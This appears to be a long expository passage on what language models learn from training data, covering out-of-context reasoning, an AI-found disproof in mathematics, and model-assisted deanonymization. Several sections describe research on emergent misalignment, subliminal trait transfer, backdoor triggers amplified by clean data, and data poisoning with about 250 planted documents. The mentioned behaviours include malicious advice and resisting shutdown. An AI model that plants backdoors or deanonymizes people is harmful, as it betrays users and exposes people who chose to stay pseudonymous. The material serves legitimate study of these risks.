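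This example doesn't prove that the model made the connection itself, because someone may have written the same sentence on the web. To rule that out, researchers invent facts and teach them to an existing model through fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on a small set of texts. In *Taken out of context* (2023), they fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of made-up chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then gave the model a question and Pangolin's name, without the description, and checked whether it replied in German. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before, and going through the copies five times worked worse than going through them once. Varying the training text helped, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

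Each description of Pangolin stated its fact outright. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) instead scattered the information so that no document stated the fact. In one task, the researchers hid a city behind a meaningless code name and trained the model on its distances from known cities. One distance is not enough to identify the city. Paris and Lima, for example, are both a little over 5,800 kilometres from New York. But Paris is about 9,700 kilometres from Tokyo and Lima about 15,500, so the distance to Tokyo would tell them apart, and a few more distances would rule out every other large city.

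After this training, the model could identify the hidden city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the conversation and no room to write out its reasoning. In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. A function that turns 3 into 17 could be x + 14 or 5x + 2, so more pairs are needed to tell which it is. For simple functions such as x + 14, 1.75x and 3x + 2, the model could write the function as computer code, work out its inverse and combine it with other functions. The results were unreliable with smaller models and more complicated functions.

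A plausible explanation is that the model already knew a great deal about Paris. Linking the code name to that knowledge improves its predictions on many examples, so training favours this link over memorising each distance. If so, the model's task was easier than Swanson's, because the model was recognising something familiar under a new name, whereas nobody had known that fish oil helps with Raynaud's.

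Later work has extended these findings, but the ability still looks unreliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes how GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictitious chatbots and later trained on examples of their answers. It could infer which chatbot had produced the examples, but only for some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could not do it at all. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work on a model that learned to choose the riskier of two options and then described itself as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which a model trained on insecure code described its code as insecure.

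*Connecting the Dots* warns that a developer who removes a dangerous fact from the training corpus may leave hints to it in many other documents. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes rebuild a missing fact from such hints, but they used harmless facts and trained the model on texts made up of hints. A real corpus would probably contain only a few hints about an obscure subject, scattered among unrelated text. The experiments on weights alone therefore support a fairly weak claim. Models have done much more impressive things when they could reason at length.

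### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. In a large grid, most points have 4 neighbours one step away but 16 neighbours √65 steps away, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight positions. Shrinking the grid until √65 steps equal one unit therefore gives about 8n pairs.

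Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, by using numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly better than a fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most mathematicians came to believe him. The best upper limit anyone had proved, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

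On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Erdős had conjectured that no such δ exists. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The quantity n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so the difference doesn't matter for any arrangement a person could draw.

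The construction starts from Erdős's grid. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored further among these numbers, such as 5, which is (2 + i) × (2 − i). These extra factors produce the many equal distances.

Algebraic number theorists study larger systems, called number fields, where a prime can split into many more factors. The model's proof uses an infinite sequence of ever larger fields and a fixed set of primes that split completely in all of them. Each pair of factors gives a choice, so the number of possible steps of length one grows exponentially with the size of the field.

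The class number and the discriminant could each cancel this growth. The class number limits how many of the choices correspond to an actual number in the field, and the discriminant measures how thinly the field's numbers are spread. But mathematicians have known since the 1960s about infinite class field towers, sequences of fields in which both quantities increase slowly enough not to cancel it. The last step turns the numbers of each field into points in the plane.

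### What the mathematicians thought was new

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and rewrote it in a few pages. The nine mathematicians found earlier sources for most of its parts. The towers come from Golod and Shafarevich, methods for controlling which primes split in them had appeared in papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and the method for producing many numbers of size one resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Other researchers had used such towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Unlike the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's, these fields had been connected before, though not on this problem.

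The new idea was to let the size of the field grow without limit. Sawin explains that this was easy to miss because anyone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally pick one larger field and take more and more of its points. That gives Erdős's bound whichever field they choose, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger fields would do better.

In the same collection, Bloom writes that to find the construction, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to explore other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the argument. For illustration, if each condition held independently for one suitable mathematician in ten, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. People did come close. Jacob Tsimerman, then at the University of Toronto,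 had looked for a counterexample using number fields and had thought of letting their size increase, but he found the idea "very scary" and made no progress.

Gowers offers a way to estimate how hard such a combination is to find. He measures the difficulty of a proof by the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert could also try every possible hint, so Gowers suggests that the total work is roughly 2^k + t, where k is the number of bits and t is the time needed once the expert has the right hint. A 10-bit hint saves about a thousand attempts, which is a lot of work for a mathematician but much less of an obstacle for a program that can keep trying.

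Gowers thinks the unit distance problem would need only a few short hints: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try a sequence of growing fields with small primes, which Sawin suggested to him. He guesses that Erdős's related problem of how few different distances n points can have, solved in the 2010s, would need many more, because its solution used several surprising ideas. But he predicts that models will soon solve problems that mathematicians can't dismiss as easier than they looked.

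Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had started looking for one a month earlier and spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to bring them together. She thinks the model contributed mainly by working on a possibility that most people had dismissed. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, most of which went into attempts at a counterexample, and concluded that current models can have original, ingenious ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). The three seem to agree on what the model did but differ over whether choosing the right known pieces counts as having a new idea.

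Outsiders can only partly check how the model chose them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, not the model's original output. It also withheld the prompts, the training data and the amount of computation. Wood adds that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work. A human author who left out such work would presumably not have known about it, but a model trained on the literature has, in some sense, seen it all. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work.

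People could extend the connection quickly once they knew about it. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. They found sets of real numbers whose sums and products both grow more slowly than he expected. The version for whole numbers is still open.

### The problems that stayed unsolved

OpenAI found the counterexample while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, so it is a success selected from an unknown number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a better idea of how rare such successes are, because it reports the failures too. On this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 difficult problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. All the attempts by those four models ran out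 of money or time.

Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, outside the benchmark's rules. In total, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts on those five and in none of its 172 attempts on the other 63. Success therefore depended much more on the problem than on chance.

Each successful attempt cost only $47 to $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of that money went on problems that Astra couldn't solve, since nobody could tell in advance which ones they were. The models had no internet access, but Epoch AI gave them an offline collection of mathematics papers, so probably many of the failures had causes other than a lack of reading material.

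The test also underrates the models. A proof counts only if it is written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model taking this test might well have found the proof but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

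The score is weak evidence about easier problems, but the success rate was also low on a broader set. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 2.5%), for a few hundred dollars each. Combinations as valuable as the unit distance result do occur, but someone who gives a model an important open problem should still expect it to fail.

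### Identifying people from what they post

Identifying the person behind a pseudonym is another way of combining published facts, and it usually takes no new ideas. If each clue fits one person in a thousand, three clues narrow eight billion people down to about eight, and a fourth would probably leave one. This assumes that the clues are independent, which they often aren't. A person's job and town, for example, tend to go together. The clues can be spread across several posts, none of which identifies the writer on its own. Someone may mention their employer's industry in one post, a university in another and an unusual hobby years later.

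In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify anonymous people online by combining details from their posts. In outline, a model summarises what a person's posts reveal, searches for people who fit, compares the most likely candidates with the summary, and either names one or declines to answer. The researchers withheld their prompts and code to make misuse harder.

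For most of the tests they used people whose identities were already public. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to LinkedIn. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a model with web search a description of each person. It identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for 86. (These add up to 337, so one person is missing from the paper's count.) Of the 251 names it gave, 90% were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

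In a separate test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its matches to be right. Specialists call the share of people found at a given precision "recall", which here doesn't mean recalling training text.

| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
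|---|---|---|
| Older method, comparing attributes such as schools and job titles | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ranking accounts by similarity only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Ranking, then models comparing the closest candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, 45.1% means about 445 people matched correctly and four or five matched wrongly. Most of the improvement came from the step that compares candidates by weighing many small clues against each other. When the model reasoned less before deciding, the share found at 99% precision fell to 36.0%. Lermen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't simply recalling who owned each account from their training data, though they can't rule out that memory helped. They suspect that most training datasets include Hacker News but not LinkedIn.

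Lermen and colleagues say that these edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link their accounts to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide. How much people post also matters. In another test, the system had to match users' posts across film forums. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

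Only one test involved people whose identities had been deliberately concealed. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details partly removed. The researchers tested the model on 33 of them who had talked about their past research. It named 11 and seems to have been right about nine, but the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. Scientists may also be unusually easy to identify because they have published papers, which most people haven't.

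Lermen and colleagues argue that an attacker would find a smaller share of people in the real world but wouldn't name the wrong person more often. This is the weaker part of their case. In the tests above, every person had a match that the system could find, but a real attacker will often look for someone who isn't in the pool, and any name is then wrong. The researchers considered this and calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That precision requires the system to wrongly name someone for no more than about one unmatched account in a million, but they tested only 5,000 unmatched accounts. A single false match among those 5,000 would have cut the precision to about 4%.

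### What remains of practical obscurity

Pseudonymous users have long relied on practical obscurity, the protection that information has when it is public but too hard to find or piece together. Lermen and colleagues conclude that this protection no longer holds for them, because a model can do in minutes, for a few dollars, what might take a person hours. They don't claim that models notice anything a skilled investigator would miss.

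The cost matters because obscurity protected people only when identifying them wasn't worth the effort. The police, or a stalker with enough time, could always put in the hours, but nobody would spend a day's work identifying a stranger who had written something mildly annoying about their employer. At $1 to $4 a profile and a success rate of 67%, each correct identification costs about $1.50 to $6. If real targets were twenty times harder to identify, each would cost about $30 to $120, which a company or an angry individual could still afford. The use of easy targets therefore casts more doubt on how many people a model can identify than on whether the cost is affordable.

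Someone trying to identify one whistleblower can check candidates by hand, so a list of possible names is useful even if most are wrong. Someone trying to identify thousands of people has to trust the system's precision, which is the least certain number in the study. That uncertainty gives the targets some protection, but only if the attacker cares about being right. An attacker who doesn't care will harm people who never wrote the posts.

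In the earlier examples, the answer surprises the user who asked the question. When a user asks a model to identify someone, the user expects a name, and the surprise falls on the person identified, who thought that a remark about a conference in 2014 and a complaint about a landlord in 2019 were unrelated. Neither remark was a mistake by itself. That person can be more careful from now on, but the old posts are public, and deleting them won't remove the copies that other people have made.

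## When training data contains patterns that nobody knew about

A model can surprise its developers as well as its users. Developers choose the sources of a training corpus and write the software that filters it, but the filtered text is far too long for anyone to read in full. The datasets used in later training stages are small enough for people to read, but even these sometimes have effects that nobody expected.

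Sometimes a model surprises people because its training data contains a pattern that nobody had noticed, and anyone who had seen the right documents would have expected what the model did. In other cases, people know what the data contains but don't foresee its effect on the model. Only the first case resembles the missing report in the bridge example.

### How a model learns what nobody meant to teach

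Training raises the probability of each next token in the data, so a model learns any pattern that helps it predict the text, whether or not anyone intended it. This matters in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) points out that developers assemble post-training data from many sources, each designed to teach one behaviour, and may never check the combined dataset.

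A developer may train a model on conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's false statement. Each conversation is fine by itself, but if few others show the assistant accepting a true statement, the model can learn to contradict anyone who states a fact, because doing so predicts the training text well. Researchers found models that rejected true facts. The problem shrank when they removed the conversations about false facts, and also when they added conversations in which the assistant accepted true ones.

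Similar failures appeared in a range of leading and open models. Changing the data changed the behaviour, which is good evidence that patterns nobody knew about affect real systems. But a reader would have had to notice what was missing from the training data as a whole, which is harder than spotting a bad document.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow flaw

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers want.

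Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and looked for it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 prompts, most of them on other subjects. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed a malicious wish to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the list from a copy trained on bad car advice began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

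All the sets of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning itself was the cause. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which suggests fine-tuning wasn't simply undoing that training. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so this model had no malicious text to imitate.

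A dataset can cause misalignment even when only some of its examples are flawed. In datasets of 6,000 examples, subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up a quarter of the examples, while insecure code had to make up three quarters.

According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other researchers have since found emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and an affected model can still refuse directly harmful requests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for a model fine-tuned on medical data, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports, based on eight answers to each of 168 prompts from other subjects.

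Those percentages are less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such a rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts, and that a loss of capability can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, but much of this came from a difference in answer length. With answer lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a reason to be cautious about a similar result from Wang and colleagues, whose insecure-code model returned almost to normal after 120 examples of secure code.

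### Where the malice comes from

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave, and narrowed the list to ten. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on passages in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

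One explanation is that a model learns from its training corpus to write in the voice of many kinds of character, including villains. When the model is then trained on dangerous car advice, strengthening the villain is an easy way to predict those answers, and the villain's other habits come with it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared the model's features for such characters with a million web documents from an open corpus to find where the features came from. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

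*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the idea that the model takes on a character, and argues that researchers can predict how the effect depends on the data from the original model's internal representation of that data. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could predict a model's detailed scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. But developers can't yet rely on the first paper's predictors, which failed when the researchers paraphrased prompts or added random tokens.

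Emergent misalignment mainly supports the claim about unforeseen effects. The researchers knew what was wrong with their 6,000 examples, because they had chosen them for that flaw. If the villain explanation is right, unread web pages also contributed. But everyone already knew that the web contains stories about villains, and reading more of them would hardly have helped anyone predict what training on insecure code would do.

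### Odd conclusions from harmless facts

Insecure code is visibly bad, but Betley and colleagues showed in December 2025 that training data can have a broad effect without containing anything wrong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe and rerun one of these experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). In the original dataset, each question asks for the name of a bird, and each answer is one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona.

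A simple calculation suggests why such a narrow dataset can have such a broad effect. Suppose a modern writer would use one of these old names one time in 100, and a writer from the 1830s one time in two. Each old name then makes the 1830s writer 50 times more likely relative to the modern one, and ten independent names make that writer about 10¹⁷ times more likely. If a model has learned to predict text from clues about its author, an old-fashioned author would be a very good explanation of the data. The figures are invented, and nobody has shown that the model does anything like this internally.

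The effect was much weaker in models with public weights, but it isn't limited to birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) counts six datasets of this type from the same work, including one that gave a model a pro-Israel slant. As with the insecure code, the researchers had read the data. Even a suspicious reader would have found no reason to remove anything from the bird data, except perhaps that it was out of date.

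### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They discard any answer that isn't made up only of numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it becomes more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, though for only four animals in the smaller Qwen2.5.

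The lists do contain a pattern, because the teacher's preference slightly changes which digits it picks. Work cited by Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the places where teacher and student would have chosen different tokens, and that it disappeared when those tokens were left out of training.

Nief and colleagues think the effect depends on a shortcut called LoRA, which most experiments with public models use because it is cheap. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

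W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r, the rank, sets the size of the correction, and α is a scaling factor. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights needs 65,536 numbers, while the full grid has about 16.8 million. Transmission was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model learned from a teacher model that favoured wolves, and every training example included Qwen's standard system prompt. At the best rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was, compared with 8.9% before training. With a different system prompt or none, the figure stayed between about 11% and 20% at every rank.

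Other 2026 results are also mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transmission in only one of four models with the basic method, and none for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, but a trait can pass between different models if the questions are varied enough. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that also process images. So the effect is real but fragile, and its strength in one model is a poor guide to its strength in another.

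A person could read every list of numbers and learn nothing about cats, so this too is an unforeseen effect rather than a pattern people could have found by reading. The missing information is the one-sentence instruction to the teacher model, which concerns where the data came from and does not appear in the data.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clarke and colleagues found cases where mixing in plenty of ordinary data made an unwanted pattern much stronger, though developers might expect it to weaken the pattern. They told a teacher model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on all the lists answered in German 72% of the time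 when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other names they tried. Researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the word or phrase that sets it off a trigger.

The table gives the share of responses that showed the unwanted trait when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted trait | Model | Trained on the flawed data alone | Clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, learned from numbers | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
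| Answering in German, learned from numbers | Gemma-3-4b | 0% | 98.7% |
| 19th-century persona, learned from bird names | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, learned from examples of cheating on tasks | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading a marked digit as a 7, learned from wrong labels | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The longer training that comes with added data was not the cause. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long produced no German, and training on twenty times as many of the teacher's lists produced at most 4%. Removing Michael's name from the lists eliminated the effect.

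Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Let t be the part of the trait that the student associates with the task of continuing numbers, and m the part it associates with Michael. In the flawed data the task and the name always occur together, so the student learns only that t + m = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. The student tends to attribute the trait to the task, so it shows no German when the researchers ask it for a story. The clean lists include the task but neither the name nor the trait, so t = 0 and m must be 1.

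These were small models, and the rule has exceptions, such as a Gemma student that learned to answer in German from 100,000 flawed lists with no clean data. But the results mean that a developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own may find nothing wrong with it, then create a backdoor by adding it to the rest of the training data.

### Whether people can foresee an effect by reading the data

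Ye and colleagues built software that searches for datasets that look ordinary but have a side effect on models trained on them. It produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers, each of which made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed, recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

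They then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Of the 25 who took part, 21 passed an attention check, and 63% of their 168 predictions were right. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours. When only the behaviour that the software had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing.

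OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets. But when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to produce. By that figure, someone who always gave this answer without reading anything would have been right more often than the human experts.

The study's software favoured, by design, datasets whose effects AI judges failed to predict, so the results don't show how often ordinary training data has effects that people would miss. Many of the effects were also modest, and some did not recur when the researchers trained the model again. A case from a commercial product is better evidence that the problem matters in practice. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that the company used what it learned to improve the training of the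 next version.

### A few planted documents

An outsider can also deliberately put a pattern into a corpus, which is called data poisoning. Much of a corpus comes from public web pages, which anyone can write. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

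The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Into each corpus they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To check that the results weren't due to chance, they trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all, and compared each model's output with and without the phrase.

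Planting 100 documents was not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training corpus. If the attacker had needed to plant 0.1% of that corpus, as in one earlier experiment, it would have taken about 600 times as much text.

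During fine-tuning, the number of flawed examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to a backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which a model memorised almost none of the made-up biographies until they reached a critical share of the corpus. But the planted documents all taught one simple association, while each biography contained its own facts, which presumably had to compete with everything else for space in the weights.

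The experiment tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and more complicated ones may need more documents. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text after planting a similar backdoor, it slowly weakened. The largest model they tested was about one-thirtieth the size of the largest Llama 3.

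Nobody has shown that 250 planted documents would be enough to make a model trained on 15 trillion tokens respond to a phrase with nonsense. If they were enough, they would make up one token in 36 million. A person who could find them could read them in about 18 hours, and after seeing the same phrase followed by nonsense 250 times, would probably guess the effect on a model. Planted documents therefore fit the claim about unread patterns better than insecure code, old bird names or lists of numbers do, although the researchers who planted them weren't surprised.

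### What people find when they look

Some corpora are public, so outsiders can examine them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes software that ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora used to train popular models. About half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. The researchers also found personal information, toxic language and a lot of text that was machine-generated or of poor quality, much of which nobody had documented before.

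"What's In My Big Data?" reports that widely used training datasets contain many duplicate documents, as well as questions from standard tests of language ability, including the Winograd Schema Challenge. These questions can mislead a developer who uses the tests to predict how a model will do on other tasks, because the model may have seen them in training. A developer who doesn't know which documents occur many times also can't tell which ones the model is likely to recite.

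*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions taken from the web. In a random sample of a million items, "invoice" was among the most common words that software could read in the images. Some of these images showed the names and addresses of businesses and customers, and the payments between them. The people who put them online may not have meant them to be public, let alone used as training data.

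Such audits are good at finding common things that someone has thought to count. Software that counts duplicates and addresses would not flag a list of old bird names. Random samples are also likely to miss anything rare. If a corpus of 15 trillion tokens consisted of 10 billion documents, a random sample of a million would have about a 1 in 40 chance of including any of 250 planted documents. Someone who already knew the trigger phrase could find all 250 with a text search.

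## Checking whether a surprising answer is true, copied or new

A user with a surprising answer wants to know where it came from and whether to believe it. The user starts from that one answer and works backward, whereas an auditor starts with a corpus and looks for what a model might learn from it.

### Four answers that look alike

Suppose the user from the bridge example asks again, and the model gives a cause for the closure that they have never heard of. The answer could be any of these:

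- An obscure truth, which is a correct statement that someone has published and the user has not read, such as the flood in the engineer's report.
- A fabrication, such as a collision with a ship that never existed.
- An unattributed copy, in which the model repeats a local historian's argument, or her exact words, without naming her.
- A new idea, which no earlier document contains. The model might compare the river's recorded height with the builder's invoices and conclude that the flood undermined one pier.

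A surprising answer can be true or false whether it is copied or new. A copied answer can repeat its source's mistakes, and many new ideas are wrong. The user therefore has to check both whether the answer is true and whether someone has said it before, and its wording doesn't help with either.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT named a dissertation from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, DeepSeek one from Harvard in 2005 and Llama one from MIT in 2007. All three titles sounded like real computer science but were wrong. Even if one had been right, a reader who didn't know Kalai's work could not have picked it out. Experts can be misled too. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting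 invented court cases that they had believed were real.

### Why a failed search settles so little

An answer often surprises users because they haven't come across the document that would confirm it. They don't know its title or wording, or even whether it exists. Finding it settles the check, but if they find nothing, the document may not exist or they may have searched badly.

In an invented example, a user thinks there is a 60% chance that an answer has an earlier source, a 30% chance that it is a fabrication and a 10% chance that it is a new idea. They search and find nothing. The table shows what they should then believe, depending on how good they are at finding sources that exist.

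| | Before searching | After a search that finds 70% of existing sources | After a search that finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an earlier source (an obscure truth or a copy) | 60% | 31% | 7% |
| Fabrication | 30% | 52% | 70% |
| New idea | 10% | 17% | 23% |

The weaker searcher still has to allow almost one chance in three that a source exists. The stronger one can nearly rule that out, but still can't tell a fabrication from a new idea, because neither has a source to find. The odds between those two stay at three to one however well anyone searches. To separate them, someone has to test the claim itself. Mathematicians can do that by checking a proof, although Feng and colleagues needed longer to search the literature than to check Aletheia's proofs. The cause of a bridge closure in 1911 can't be checked that way.

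One simple test, which needs no documents, is to ask the model the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Scattered answers like these are a strong sign that a model is guessing. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the answer is true, because a model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it every time, and a model with sampling turned off will repeat the same guess.

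### Why a model has to guess some birthdays

Kalai and colleagues argue that some fabrications result from the statistics of training, even if the corpus contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from their name, for example, so a model can state it reliably only if some text gave it.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we removed one mention at random, there would be a one in five chance that the remaining 999 did not give that person's birthday. If we instead collected one more mention from the same sources, we should expect about the same chance that it concerned someone new. This way of estimating what a sample has missed is called the Good–Turing estimate.

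A base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, imitates the text it learned from, so it will write birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as its sources would, which is 20% of the time. It can only guess one of 365 dates for those people and will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its error rate on birthdays will be 20% × 364/365, or 19.95%. Kalai and colleagues therefore give the rule that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training.

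The argument uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many facts the corpus left out, so it would hold even if a model remembered all 200 of those birthdays perfectly. If the model also forgets some of what it saw, as the small capacity of its weights suggests, its error rate will be higher.

### The general version of the argument

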